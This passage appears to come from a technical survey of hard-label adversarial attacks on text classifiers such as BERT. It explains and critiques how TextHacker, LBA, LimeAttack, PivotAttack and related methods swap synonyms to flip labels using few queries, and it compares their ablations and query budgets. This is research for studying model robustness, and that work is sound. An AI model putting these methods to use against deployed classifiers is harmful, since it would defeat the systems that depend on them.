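1. The attacker inserts every synonym in turn and encodes each resulting text as a vector with the Universal Sentence Encoder.
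2. They draw five random directions and record for each vector which side of each direction it falls on. This gives every text a five-digit code of zeros and ones, and texts with the same code form a cluster.
3. They query one random text from each cluster and keep the most similar one that is still misclassified.

Five binary digits allow at most 2⁵ = 32 clusters, so the step takes at most 32 queries instead of 50. It takes fewer when synonyms share a code. Two vectors at an angle θ (in degrees) get the same code with probability (1 − θ/180)⁵, which is 46% for a cosine of 0.9 and 72% for a cosine of 0.98. Swapping one word barely changes the vector of a long review, so the synonyms fall into fewer clusters and the search takes fewer queries but is coarser.

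Clustering assumes that one member can represent the rest. This is risky here because an adversarial example is a text that the sentence encoder places near another text but the victim model labels differently. If the attacker queries a member that gets the correct label, they discard the whole cluster, including any members that would have fooled the model.

In SSPAttack, the attacker next searches the synonyms of the word they have just found. They shift that word's vector at random, measure the change in similarity, and use it to choose another word, much as in TextHoaxer. As printed, the formulas move the attacker away from a shift that raised similarity, probably because of a sign error. The final word can be a synonym of a synonym, which gives the attacker more options but can take the text further from its original meaning. HQA-Attack also samples the transition word's neighbours,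 but always takes the final word from the original word's synonym set.

Qiu and colleagues also change the random start. They use an attention network to weight each word by importance, then choose which words to replace first by drawing them with probability proportional to the weight plus one. Adding one reduces the differences between words, so a word with half of all the attention is only 1.5 times as likely to be drawn first as a word with none.

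The ablation, on short film reviews from the SST-2 dataset with BERT as the victim and at most 1,000 queries, fits this:

| Version | Words changed | Similarity | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 10.5% | 89.7% | 302 |
| Random start | 10.7% | 88.9% | 290 |
| No restoration | 11.2% | 88.3% | 344 |
| No cluster search | 12.6% | 87.8% | 206 |
| No search among synonyms of synonyms | 11.4% | 89.2% | 274 |

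The attention start barely changes the perturbation rate and doesn't save queries. The cluster search helps most, but it uses about 96 queries per text. Qiu and colleagues don't compare it with testing the same number of synonyms at random, so their results don't show whether the clusters themselves help.

The number of queries needed at one position is also a poor guide to the total an attack uses. In one of their examples, SSPAttack used 79 queries, HQA-Attack 74 and the cluster attack 22 to produce the same text, a review with "enamored" replaced by "entranced". A full traversal at that position would have taken 50 queries. The two older attacks used the rest of their queries on initialization, restoration and other positions or rounds.

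## Learning which words matter from label changes with TextHacker and LBA

In the attacks described so far, the attacker uses each label to accept or reject a text, or at most to choose the next synonym at one position, and then discards it. In TextHacker (2022) and LBA (2026), the attacker records which swaps brought back the correct label and which didn't, and uses the record to choose later swaps.

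### Why the labels of adversarial examples are more informative

A word swap is much more likely to change the label of an adversarial example than that of a normal text, and both attacks rely on this. In the toy example, the original review has a sum of 3.0, well above the threshold of 1.4, and it stays positive if the attacker replaces "film" with "flick", "moving" with "touching" or "story" with "tale". But in the adversarial example "A tremendous flick with a moving story", restoring either "great" or "film" brings back the positive label.

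If a swap changes the label with probability p, the attacker learns −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits from the answer on average. That is 1 bit if p is 1 in 2, 0.29 bits if it is 1 in 20, and 0.08 bits if it is 1 in 100.

Yu and colleagues, who developed TextHacker, take this observation from Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), whose *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* defends a classifier by giving each cluster of synonyms a single code. A test by Wang, Xiong and He (2021) in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* also supports it. They took 1,000 news items that WordCNN classified correctly, attacked them with TextFooler, and masked random words in both the original and adversarial versions. With 40% of the words masked, WordCNN still classified over 90% of the original texts correctly, and it now classified half of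 the adversarial ones correctly.

That test masks about 15 words of an average news item, so it doesn't show how often a single swap is enough. TextFooler also stops as soon as the label flips, so its texts end up close to the boundary. A text produced by a random start can be much further away. In the toy example, if the attacker restores a single original word right after the random start, only one of the four words brings back the positive label.

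An earlier attack shows why it is hard to learn from normal texts. *Learning to Attack* (Zang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) uses reinforcement learning and rewards each swap by how much it lowers the correct label's score. With labels only, every swap that fails to flip the label gets the same reward of −1, so the attacker can't tell a near miss from a useless change. Zang and colleagues expected this version to perform poorly, so they first trained the attack on a substitute model whose scores they could see. It then needed about 70 queries per film review against ALBERT, a relative of BERT, while a genetic attack that used the same synonyms and only labels needed 299. TextHacker needs no substitute model because the attacker starts learning only after finding an adversarial example.

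### TextHacker's weight table

The weight table has a row for each word in the text and a column for each word allowed in its place (the original and, in the experiments, four synonyms). Every entry starts at zero. A high entry means that the word has helped keep the text misclassified. The sum of a row is the weight of that position, and a high weight means that changes there have tended to restore the correct label.

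After each query, the attacker updates two entries at every position they have just changed:

| Label after the swap | New word | Old word | Position weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still wrong | +r | −2r | −r |
| Correct again | −r | +2r | +r |

If the text stays adversarial after a substitution, the new word evidently works, so Yu and colleagues want its weight to rise. The position evidently matters little, so they also want the sum of its row to fall. Adding r to the new word's weight and subtracting 2r from the old word's does both, because the row's sum changes by r − 2r = −r.

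In the experiments, r is 0.5. Suppose the attacker has "A tremendous flick with a moving story" and a table of zeros. Here are three queries, all for texts that end in "with a moving story":

| Swap | New text | Sum | Label | Changes to word weights | Position weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "flick" to "film" | A tremendous film | 1.5 | positive | "film" −0.5, "flick" +1.0 | +0.5 |
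| "tremendous" to "fine" | A fine flick | 0.8 | negative | "fine" +0.5, "tremendous" −1.0 | −0.5 |
| "flick" to "film" | A fine film | 1.3 | negative | "film" +0.5, "flick" −1.0 | 0 |

The attacker rejects the first text and keeps the other two. The last has only one changed word.

After the second query, the position of "great" ranks below that of "film" in the table, although "great" has the largest weight in the toy model. The attacker had replaced "tremendous" with another working substitute, which showed that "tremendous" was unnecessary but not that "great" could be restored, and the rule treats the two cases alike. A later attempt to restore "great" would bring back the positive label and raise the position's weight to zero. Such mistakes can therefore be corrected, but each correction takes a query.

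### Choosing positions and words

To choose what to change next, the attacker draws from the positions that still hold a substitute, with probability

pᵢ = [1 − σ(Wᵢ)] ÷ Σ [1 − σ(Wⱼ)], where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and Wᵢ is the position weight. The sum runs over the positions that still hold a substitute. Low weights make a position more likely to come up. After the second query above, the attacker would draw the position of "great" 62% of the time and that of "film" 38% of the time.

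At each chosen position, the attacker either restores the original word or draws a word from the row, with equal probability. Each word in the row is drawn with probability proportional to σ of its weight. If the row for "great" also contains "superb" and "good", which still have weights of zero, the draw gives "fine" 26% of the time, "tremendous" 11%, and each of the other three words 21%.

Yu and colleagues use the sigmoid σ because their rewards are crude and can push the weights too far apart. A position with a weight of −2 is 7.4 times as likely to be chosen as one with a weight of +2. If the attacker used exponentials instead, as HLBB does for choosing parents, it would be 55 times as likely.

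The sigmoid evens out the probabilities only among strongly negative weights, though. Positions with weights of −5 and −10 are almost equally likely to be chosen, but one with a weight of +5 is about 150 times as likely to be chosen as one with +10. The attacker will therefore leave a position alone once it has proved important several times, even if a different synonym there would let other original words return.

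### Local search and recombination

The attack begins with a random start that changes more words than HLBB's. The attacker randomly redraws every word at once from the original word and its synonyms, queries the classifier for one label, and repeats this until the label changes. If the original word and its four synonyms are equally likely to be drawn, about 80% of the words that have synonyms will change. The attack has no separate step for restoring original words.

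The attacker then alternates between local search and recombination. In local search, they change at most five positions, chosen as above, and keep the new text if it is still misclassified. In recombination, they draw two texts from the population and build a third, taking each word from one or the other. They use the weights to favour the word that has worked better, which HLBB's crossover does not do.

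With a population of four, each generation adds two recombined texts, and the attacker runs eight local searches on each of the six texts. That takes 48 queries, so a budget of 2,000 covers about 40 generations. The attacker keeps the four fittest texts for the next generation. A text's fitness is the share of its words that are unchanged, or zero if the victim model classifies it correctly.

A closer synonym doesn't raise this measure by itself. Replacing "tremendous" with "fine" left the toy text's fitness at 5/7, but it allowed "film" to return, which raised the fitness to 6/7. Local search never chooses a position that already has its original word. Recombination can bring a substitute back from the other parent, but once every text in the population has the original word at some position, the attacker can't change that position again.

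### What the weight table adds

Yu and colleagues tested altered versions of the attack against BERT on IMDB reviews, with 2,000 queries per text and their usual 25% limit on changed words.

| Version | Success rate | Words changed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextHacker | 81.5% | 3.4% | 82.3% |
| No weight table | 79.6% | 6.2% | 77.5% |
| Weight table without the hybrid search | 22.4% | 11.9% | 71.5% |
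| HLBB's mutation instead of local search | 79.1% | 6.1% | 77.5% |
| HLBB's crossover instead of recombination | 81.3% | 3.7% | 81.9% |
| Local search with random synonyms | 80.2% | 5.3% | 77.8% |
| Local search that only restores original words | 81.0% | 5.3% | 76.4% |

Without the weight table, TextHacker changes about 13 words in a review of average length instead of seven. This is worse than HLBB and TextHoaxer, which changed 4.8% and 5.1% of the words under the same conditions. So TextHacker's lower perturbation rate on IMDB depends on the table, and the rest of its search is no better than the older methods at removing changes.

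The version with HLBB's mutation performs almost the same as the one with no weight table, probably because random mutation ignores the weights. If so, the swap mostly measures the table's contribution a second time. The result with HLBB's crossover suggests that recombination depends much less on the table.

The random start had already flipped the labels of most texts, so the fall to 22.4% without the hybrid search probably comes from the 25% limit on changes. This version greedily replaces sampled words with synonyms, which probably leaves too many changes after 2,000 queries to meet that limit. A greedy search that also restored original words would be a fairer test of the table by itself.

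Yu and colleagues also compare the learned weights with word importance computed from BERT's scores. In heat maps for a few example texts, the two agree on the most important words. One example is a question that begins "What movie is the saying odoyle rules in". TextHacker changes only "movie" and "rules", which changes the predicted label from entertainment to education. HLBB changes four words in the same text and TextHoaxer changes five. The examples support the idea that label changes can reveal which words matter, but without a correlation over many texts it is hard to tell how accurate the weights usually are.

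### One reward for several words

Changing several positions per query lets the attacker cover a long review in fewer queries, but every changed position receives the same reward. If restoring five words brings back the correct label, the attacker raises the weights of all five positions, even if only one word was responsible. These errors can average out when each position is tested many times alongside different positions.

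On IMDB, Yu and colleagues found that limits below five positions lowered the success rate and raised the share of changed words, while limits above five also raised that share. They then used five on every dataset. Five positions make up a quarter of a 20-word film review and more than half of an eight-word hypothesis, so the best limit for short texts may well be lower.

A deeper problem is that a position's importance can depend on the other words. In the toy example, restoring "film" brings back the positive label if "tremendous" is in the text but not if "fine" is. Its weight went up after the first of these tests and down after the second, and no single number can represent both results. Liang and colleagues similarly criticize methods that rank words in isolation, saying they often highlight function words and miss groups of words that matter together.

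*SGFL-Attack* keeps the idea of rewarding or punishing words according to label changes, but the attacker also uses word vectors to judge which words and positions matter, and stores earlier results to avoid querying the same text twice. The word vectors could help most at the beginning, when TextHacker's table is still empty.

### LBA's objection to greedy search

Guo and colleagues, who developed LBA, object that most hard-label attacks are greedy. The attacker picks one position, chooses a substitute, and moves on to the next. With 13 changed positions and 50 synonyms each, one pass covers at most 13 × 51 = 663 texts out of about 10²² combinations. The best word at one position depends on the words at the others, as with "superb" in the toy example.

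The objection applies to a single pass, but several earlier attacks partly avoid it. HLBB keeps a population of candidate texts, LeapAttack accepts texts that are less similar to the original than the last one, and HQA-Attack returns to earlier texts after repeated failures. The objection applies least to TextHacker, which changes up to five positions together. TextHacker is also the closest of these attacks to LBA, but Guo and colleagues left it out of their experiments. The published results for the two attacks use different budgets, synonym sets and limits, so they can't show whether LBA learns more from the same number of labels.

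### Sampling before spending a query

The attacker in LBA samples whole combinations of substitutes instead of improving one text position by position. Ideally, they would draw texts from a distribution in which good adversarial examples are common. They don't know that distribution, so they build an approximation and revise it as the classifier returns labels.

The sampling follows the Metropolis–Hastings method, which other attacks had already used on text. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, give the standard rule. From the current text x, the attacker proposes a new text x′ with probability g(x′|x) and accepts it with probability

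α(x′|x) = min(1, [π(x′) g(x|x′)] ÷ [π(x) g(x′|x)]),

where π is the target, the distribution that the samples should follow. If the attacker rejects x′, they stay at x and make another proposal. The two g terms correct for proposals that are easier to make in one direction than in the other.

Zhang and colleagues set the target to the text's probability under a language model multiplied by the victim model's probability for the wrong label. The second factor requires the victim model's scores. It also takes many queries, because the attacker tests up to 30 candidate words on the victim model before each replacement. On IMDB, the black-box version averaged 1,372 queries per text.

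LBA's target also has two factors:

π(x′) ∝ A(x′) × Q(x′).

Q is the quality of the text, which Guo and colleagues use as their objective. It is a weighted sum of scores for few changes, similarity, grammar and fluency. A, which they call aggressiveness, uses the frequency of label flips in the attack so far in place of the victim model's probability. For a text that the attacker hasn't yet queried, this frequency has to come from earlier texts that share some of its substitutions.

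Half the weight in Q goes to keeping the number of changes low. This addresses a weakness that *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (2024) identifies in Zhang and colleagues' attack, which improves fluency but has no way to reduce the number of modified words.

Neither factor requires a new label, so the attacker can apply the acceptance rule before querying the victim model. Suppose the current text has a flip frequency of 0.5 and a quality of 0.6, for a product of 0.30, and that a move between two texts is equally likely to be proposed in either direction. A new text with a flip frequency of 0.4 and a quality of 0.8 has a higher product, 0.32, so the attacker always accepts it and queries its label. Another text with a flip frequency of 0.1 and a quality of 0.9 has a product of 0.09. The attacker accepts it with probability 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.3, and otherwise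 discards it without using a query.

TextHacker's attacker uses the weights to decide what to propose, but must query the classifier for each proposal. LBA's attacker can discard any number of unpromising combinations without a query, using only computing time. The sampler also sometimes accepts a text with a lower product, so it can leave a local optimum.

### Does the sampling converge?

Guo and colleagues claim that their sampling converges. The usual argument for Metropolis–Hastings starts from how often the attacker moves from x to x′ when the samples already follow π. The frequency is

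π(x) g(x′|x) α(x′|x) = min[π(x) g(x′|x), π(x′) g(x|x′)].

The right-hand side stays the same when x and x′ are swapped, so moves in the two directions cancel out and the samples continue to follow π. The samples also approach π from any starting text under mild conditions, mainly that the attacker can reach any permitted text from any other.

This argument holds only if the target is fixed. The target is fixed in Zhang and colleagues' attack because the language model and the victim model don't change. The rule in *Frauds Bargain Attack* (2023), another attack of this type, also assumes a given target. In LBA, the attacker makes a query after accepting each text, and the answer changes the flip frequencies. The target therefore stays the same only while the attacker is rejecting proposals, so the standard proof doesn't cover the whole attack.

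The sampler may still converge. If the attacker has seen a substitution in n queried texts, one more text can change its flip frequency by at most 1 ÷ (n + 1). The target therefore changes less and less, and samplers with such shrinking changes can converge under further conditions. It would help if the attacker kept trying every substitution now and then, but that may not happen if the target is a product. Suppose a substitution flips the label in 60% of the texts that contain it, but the first two tests fail, which has a probability of 16%. Its frequency is then zero, and if that makes the whole product zero, the attacker won't accept another text with that substitution. Smoothing the frequencies, for instance by starting every count above zero, would prevent this.

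Even a sampler that converges may converge to the wrong distribution, because the frequencies depend on which words the attacker has tested together. In the toy example, an attacker who has mostly paired "superb" with "flick" will overrate "A superb film with a moving story", which has few changes and a high similarity but is still classified correctly. LBA considers whole combinations of words when it proposes texts, but its estimates of which texts will work may not account for those combinations.

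Long-run convergence matters little for an attack with 50 to 1,000 queries per text. The attacker needs one good adversarial example rather than a representative sample. In *Frauds Bargain Attack*, for example, the attacker returns the misclassified candidate with the fewest changes. Guo and colleagues show that LBA's results improve with larger query budgets, but any search that keeps its best text would improve with more attempts. Comparing runs from several starting texts would be a better test of convergence.

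### What each half of the target contributes

Guo and colleagues ran LBA against BERT on MR film reviews, using only one factor of the target at a time. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, here GPT-2, predicts a text, so lower values indicate more fluent text.

| Target | Words changed | Similarity | Perplexity | Accepted texts that flipped the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 16.6% | 0.835 | 237 | 21.8% |
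| Aggressiveness only | 19.6% | 0.828 | 263 | 30.6% |
| Both | 14.0% | 0.848 | 209 | 28.8% |

Adding the flip frequencies to the quality score raises the share of accepted texts that fool BERT from 21.8% to 28.8%. If about 40 of the 50 queries remain after the random start, the attack has 11 or 12 adversarial examples to choose from instead of about nine. Using aggressiveness alone gives the highest hit rate but the worst texts, presumably because heavily altered texts flip the label more easily.

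Learning from label changes explains only part of LBA's lead. With 50 queries, TextHoaxer, the best of the older hard-label attacks in this test, changed 21.6% of the words. Sampling by quality alone cut this to 16.6%, and adding learning from the labels cut it to 14.0%, so about two-thirds of the improvement doesn't depend on flip frequencies. Part of that two-thirds may reflect the choice of objective, because the quality score directly rewards a low perturbation rate, the measure used in this comparison.

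The query budget in this ablation is somewhat uncertain. Guo and colleagues report 100 queries, but every figure for the full attack exactly matches their main results for 50 queries. With 100 queries, the full attack changed only 12.4% of the words. If the reduced versions did have 100 queries, the table understates how much the combination helps.

They also tried six sets of weights for the quality score, with 100 queries per text. The share of changed words ranged from 12.4% for the weights they chose to 15.5% for a set that put most of the weight on grammar and fluency. Moving a tenth of the total weight from similarity to making fewer changes unexpectedly raised the share from 12.4% to 13.9%. On a 20-word review the difference is only 0.3 words, so it could be chance. The main results also report 12.4%, which suggests that Guo and colleagues chose the weights on the same reviews they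 used for the comparison. This probably makes LBA's results on MR look slightly better than they should, but even the worst of the six settings changed fewer words than any of the older hard-label attacks with the same number of queries.

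## Attacks that start from the original text

In all the attacks described so far, the attacker heavily alters the text and then repairs it. An attacker can instead rank the words of the original text by their influence on the label, then replace the most influential ones until the label flips. TextFooler does this using the classifier's confidence scores. *LimeAttack* calls this approach an inside-to-outside path because the attacker begins on the correct side of the decision boundary.

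Ranking words by importance is difficult with labels alone, since deleting one word at a time gives most words an importance of zero. TextDecepter, LimeAttack and PivotAttack deal with this by querying texts with larger parts missing, whose labels change more often. The attacker uses these texts only as tests, so they don't need to resemble the original.

### TextDecepter's partial texts

Among hard-label attacks that swap synonyms, Saxena's *TextDecepter* has a better claim to be first than HLBB, by Maheshwary and colleagues. It appeared online in August 2020, four months before HLBB. Maheshwary and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they were the first to explore the hard-label setting for language, but they also cite a hard-label attack from 2017, which relies on a generative network and needs training data.

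TextDecepter finds the most important sentence, then the critical word in it, and replaces that word with a synonym. It chooses the synonym using what Saxena calls aggregates, which are partial texts from the sentence ranking that still get the original label. The method assumes that the sentences' contributions to a class are additive.

Suppose the toy review, "A great film with a moving story", has a second sentence that adds 1.0 to its sum, for a total of 4.0. The model outputs "positive" above 1.4. The whole review stays positive if "great" is replaced with "superb", "tremendous" or "fine", so the attacker can't tell from the label which word lowers the sum most. If the attacker submits only the first sentence, the sum is 1.8 with "superb", 1.5 with "tremendous" and 1.3 with "fine", so only "fine" flips the label. The attacker can then put "fine" into the whole review and look for a second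 substitution.

Saxena also tested the attack without aggregates, so that it accepts a synonym only if it flips the full text. Removing the aggregates raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 30.9% to 63.2% on IMDB and from 42.4% to 75.0% on MR. The reduced version succeeded on 28% of the IMDB reviews and 17% of the MR reviews that BERT had classified correctly. These figures roughly indicate how often a single swap is enough, at least with Saxena's synonyms. MR reviews are mostly one sentence long, so their aggregates are presumably parts of a sentence.

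The full attack is fairly slow. Against BERT, it averaged 190 queries per MR review and 1,720 per IMDB review, with success rates of 53% and 65%.

### LimeAttack's linear fit

LimeAttack takes its ranking from LIME, a method for explaining the predictions of a model whose workings are hidden. The attacker makes copies of the text with random words masked, gets a label for each copy, and fits a linear model that predicts the label from the words left in:

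g(x') = θ₀ + Σ θᵢzᵢ,

where zᵢ is 1 if the copy x' still has the i-th word and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficients minimise

Σ πⱼ (yⱼ − g(xⱼ))² + Ω(θ), with πⱼ = exp(−dⱼ² ÷ σ²).

Here yⱼ is the label of the j-th copy (say 1 for the original class and 0 for any other), Ω counts the non-zero coefficients, and the weight πⱼ depends on how far the copy is from the original. A large θᵢ means that removing the word tends to change the original label. The attacker ranks the words by these coefficients, leaving out stop words.

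Masking several words at once can reveal important words that deleting one word at a time would miss. Suppose "moving" had a weight of 2 in the toy review, the same as "great". Deleting either word would leave a sum of 2, so the label would stay positive and both words would seem unimportant. If the attacker instead masks each word with a probability of one half, the label is positive in all the copies that keep "great" and in half of those that don't. With enough copies, the coefficient for "great" is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. "Moving" gets the same coefficient, and the other words get zero.

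LimeAttack, however, makes only as many copies as the text has tokens. An average MR review has 18, so the attacker has 18 labels to fit 19 coefficients (or fewer coefficients if stop words are removed before the fit). In this example, even a simple comparison of the roughly nine copies that keep an irrelevant word with the nine that don't would have a standard error of about 0.2, while the true effect of "great" is 0.5. If all 18 copies keep the original label, the words can't be ranked.

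The distance weights probably don't help either. LimeAttack uses the cosine between the two patterns of kept words as d, and sets σ to 25. The cosine is at most 1, so the weights lie between 0.998 and 1, and every copy counts almost equally unless the code rescales the distances.

### How much of the budget goes on ranking?

With one query per token, ranking takes 18% of a 100-query budget on an average MR review and 43% on an average news item. Yahoo questions average 151 words, so ranking alone would exceed the budget. *LimeAttack* still reports a 37.4% success rate against BERT on that dataset and doesn't explain how this is possible. The successes may come mostly from questions much shorter than average.

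The attacker then uses beam search, which means keeping several partly altered texts instead of one:

1. They replace the highest-ranked word with each of its 50 synonyms and ask for the labels.
2. If any of these texts are misclassified, they return the one most similar to the original.
3. Otherwise, they keep the three most similar texts, the three least similar and three random ones from the rest, and go on to the next word with all nine.

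The mixed rule keeps the least similar texts as well as the most similar because similarity doesn't show which text is closest to a label change, and a distant synonym may do more to change the label. With BERT on MR and up to 1,000 queries, the mixed rule succeeded on 39.3% of texts, compared with 35.8% when keeping only the most similar texts and 31.5% when keeping only the least similar.

Because of the beam, every word after the first can take many more queries. The first takes up to 50 and the second up to 9 × 50 = 450. On an average MR review with a limit of 100 queries, 32 remain after the ranking and the first word, so the attacker tests one word thoroughly and begins on another. Consistent with this, LimeAttack changed 5.9% of the words in its successful attacks on BERT, or about one word in 18.

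The order in which the attack takes the words therefore matters. Replacing the ranking with a random order lowered success at 1,000 queries from 39.3% to 30.1% on MR and from 36.5% to 32.1% on SST-2. The random order also took slightly more queries on average (157 against 153 on MR), so the ranking saved more queries than it used. On MR, the ranked attack did almost as well with 100 queries (29.2%) as the unranked one did with 1,000.

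A more sophisticated ranking helps little. Replacing the linear model with a decision tree or with SHAP, another explanation method, changed the success rate by at most 0.2 percentage points at 100 queries and raised it by about two points at 2,000. This suggests that the number of labels limits the ranking more than the choice of model does.

### PivotAttack's search for a pivot set

To avoid ranking words in isolation, as LimeAttack does, Liang and colleagues have the attacker look for a pivot set, a small set of words that is enough to hold the label in place. For a set S, they define the retention precision as

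p_S = the probability that a copy keeps the original label when S is intact and the other words are masked at random.

The attacker looks for the smallest S for which p_S is at least τ = 0.85. In the toy review with its original weights, the label is positive whenever "great" is present. If the attacker keeps one word and masks each of the others with probability one half, the retention precision is 1 for "great" and 0.5 for any other word, so the pivot set is just "great". In an example that Liang and colleagues take from MR, "shaping one great character interaction throughline", "great" scores highest but is still below τ, so the pivot set is "great" and "character".

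The attacker builds the set as follows:

1. They query five masked copies of the text to see how easily the label changes. If it seems too stable, they skip the search for a pivot set.
2. Starting from an empty set, they treat each word as a candidate to add and estimate p_S for each resulting set from masked copies.
3. They add the best word and repeat until the set reaches τ or the search has used 80% of the budget.
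4. They replace the pivot words with close synonyms, then go on to other words in the order of their estimates if queries remain.

The step of choosing a word is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who wants to find the best-paying slot machine in as few plays as possible. Each candidate set is a machine, and one query is one play. Liang and colleagues use KL-LUCB, an algorithm that directs queries to the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. After N queries on a set with an observed retention precision of p, its upper and lower bounds are the largest and smallest values of q for which

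p log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q)) < β ÷ N.

The left side measures how poorly q fits the observed labels, and β grows slowly with the number of rounds. Sampling stops when the best competing candidate's upper bound exceeds the leading candidate's lower bound by at most a tolerance ε.

### What the guarantee amounts to

The algorithm comes with a guarantee. If S* is the best candidate and S is the chosen one, then

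P(p_S ≥ p_S* − ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

Liang and colleagues set ε to 0.9 and δ to 0.85, which guarantees only that the chosen set's retention precision is within 0.9 of the best candidate's at least 15% of the time. If the best candidate's retention precision is 0.9 or less, every candidate meets this condition. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the chosen set would be within 0.1 of the best at least 95% of the time.

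The test for accepting a pivot set is similarly weak, since it requires only a 15% probability that p_S reaches τ. The bounds give almost no assurance that the bandit lets the attacker distinguish real anchors from statistical noise, although Liang and colleagues say it does.

The query limit makes a stronger guarantee impractical. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating one probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 184 queries, and an 18-word review has 18 candidates in the first round. Even five initial queries per candidate would take 90, exceeding the search's limit of 80, unless one masked copy can count towards several candidates. On a Yelp review of average length, the attacker couldn't query every candidate even once.

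The estimates may still be useful without a meaningful guarantee. In a test with 300 queries, removing the bandit step lowered the success rate from 15.2% to 13.6% on Yelp and from 49.8% to 46.3% on MR. Removing the preliminary check of five copies lowered it to 13.8% on Yelp and 47.9% on MR. Liang and colleagues say the check avoids wasting queries on texts that are unlikely to flip. Giving up on those texts wouldn't raise the success rate, so the attacker presumably continues without a pivot set and uses the saved queries for substitutions.

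### Holding a label and changing it

Changing a pivot set doesn't necessarily flip the label, even though leaving the set intact is enough to keep it. If "great" and "moving" both had a weight of 2, either word alone would be a valid pivot set, and replacing one would leave the other to keep the label in place. The attacker would have to change both, but a search for the smallest set stops after finding one. LimeAttack's linear model, which supposedly ignores how words interact, would give both words a high coefficient.

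PivotAttack partly makes up for this by going on to the words outside the set. "Moving" would have a high estimate of its own, so it would probably come next. But randomising the order of these later words hardly changed the results, which suggests that few attacks succeed at that stage.

Liang and colleagues give an example in which LimeAttack selects the function words "even" and "it". However, LimeAttack is supposed to remove stop words, and "it" is on the usual stop-word list, so the comparison may have used LimeAttack's ranking without this filter.

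In both attacks, masking measures the effect of removing a word, but the attacker can only replace the word with a synonym. Removing "great" from the toy review lowers the score by 2 points, while replacing it with "superb" lowers it by only 1.2. So a word can rank first even if none of its synonyms flips the label.

### A quick flip or a small change

Liang and colleagues argue against starting far from the original text because the attacker then has to search a vast space to work back toward it, which uses many queries and damages the text. But an attacker who starts from the original may run out of queries before the label flips.

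Guo and colleagues show how large that risk is by comparing five random-start attacks on BERT with TextFooler, which starts from the original text and also uses the model's scores. They set no limit on how many words an attack could change.

| Dataset | Queries per text | Random start: success | Random start: words changed | TextFooler: success | TextFooler: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
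| MR | 50 | 90.7% | 14.0–31.0% | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| MR | 150 | 94.6% | 12.1–24.1% | 73.2% | 14.9% |
| Yelp | 200 | 97.1% | 8.2–34.2% | 32.2% | 7.7% |
| Yelp | 600 | 99.6% | 6.6–20.2% | 80.1% | 8.3% |
| IMDB | 400 | 87.3% | 4.2–22.9% | 40.3% | 3.1% |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 93.3% | 3.7–18.8% | 75.0% | 5.4% |

With the smallest query budgets, the random start flips two to seven times as many labels as TextFooler, though TextFooler changes fewer words. TextFooler needs about 20 queries to rank the words of an MR review, so with a budget of 50 it often runs out of queries before it has tried all the synonyms for one word. An attacker without scores would probably do worse.

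But attacks that start from the original text don't always change fewer words. With the larger budgets, LBA, the best of the random-start attacks, changed fewer words than TextFooler on all three datasets, even though it succeeded on many more texts, including the harder ones that TextFooler failed to flip.

A tight limit on changed words favors attacks that start from the original text. LimeAttack counts an attack as successful only if it changes less than 10% of the words, which allows one change in an 18-word review. An attack that starts with eight random changes has to undo seven of them, while one that starts from the original needs only one good swap. Under this limit, with 100 queries on MR with BERT, LimeAttack succeeded on 29.2% of texts and the four random-start attacks on 26.5% to 27.0%. Most of the random start's advantage in the table above therefore comes from texts that exceed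 this limit.

Much of the benefit of starting from the original text may not depend on the ranking. Liang and colleagues tested reduced versions of PivotAttack on WordLSTM with 100 queries. The last four rows show full attacks from the same experiments.

| Version | Success on Yelp | Success on MR |
|---|---|---|
| PivotAttack | 16.8% | 50.6% |
| Random words instead of a pivot set | 13.7% | 46.0% |
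| Fixed 10% limit on changed words | 14.4% | 47.2% |
| Random order after the pivot set | 16.6% | 50.2% |
| LimeAttack | 11.9% | 48.3% |
| TextHacker | 14.5% | 44.9% |
| LeapAttack | 10.9% | 45.2% |
| HLBB | 11.1% | 41.7% |

Even with randomly chosen words, PivotAttack does better than LeapAttack and HLBB on both datasets. Its limit on changed words complicates the comparison, however. PivotAttack allows a share of

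h = min(h_max, 0.1 + remaining queries ÷ number of words).

With 20 queries left on an 18-word review, the second term is 1.2, so the limit is h_max, whose value Liang and colleagues don't give. With a fixed limit of 10%, PivotAttack falls just behind TextHacker on Yelp and behind LimeAttack on MR. Liang and colleagues don't make clear whether the other attacks also had to keep to 10%. If so, PivotAttack's lead on these two datasets comes from its looser limit.

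Attacks that start from the original text have the most trouble with texts that need several changes. LimeAttack's success rate against BERT on MR rose from 29.2% with 100 queries to 39.3% with 1,000 and 47.6% with no limit, so many of its failures on small budgets were texts it hadn't finished searching. Long texts make this worse. With 1,000 queries, LimeAttack led or tied in five of seven comparisons with random-start attacks, and it lost on AG News and Yahoo, which have the longest texts in that test. On an average news item, 1,000 queries are enough to rank the words and run beam search on about three of them. On an average Yahoo question, they cover fewer. The 10% limit on changed words would allow 15 changes in that question, and a random-start attack can make them all within a few dozen queries.

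Ranking words can also waste queries on very easy texts. One 36-word Yahoo question is about what a "suicide" is in basketball. HLBB, TextHoaxer and LeapAttack each needed six queries to change the label by replacing only "basketball". LimeAttack needed 39 queries to replace the same word. If its ranking used one query per word, the search used only three.

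## Query budgets and perturbation rates compared

The newest comparisons, from 2026, use small query budgets. Guo and colleagues test LBA with 50 to 1,000 queries per text and put no limit on the number of changed words. Liang and colleagues test PivotAttack with 100 queries and a base limit of 10%. Earlier experiments mostly allowed 1,000 or 2,000 queries, or let each attack run until it stopped improving. The results below are for BERT unless another victim model is named.

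### LBA with 50 to 1,000 queries

Perturbation rates are easier to judge as numbers of words. At the average lengths, 10% of an MR sentence is two words, 3% of an IMDB review is about six, and 16% of an SNLI hypothesis is little more than one. Converted in this way, the results of Guo and colleagues give these numbers of changed words per text:

| Dataset | Queries per text | HLBB | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack | LBA |
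|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
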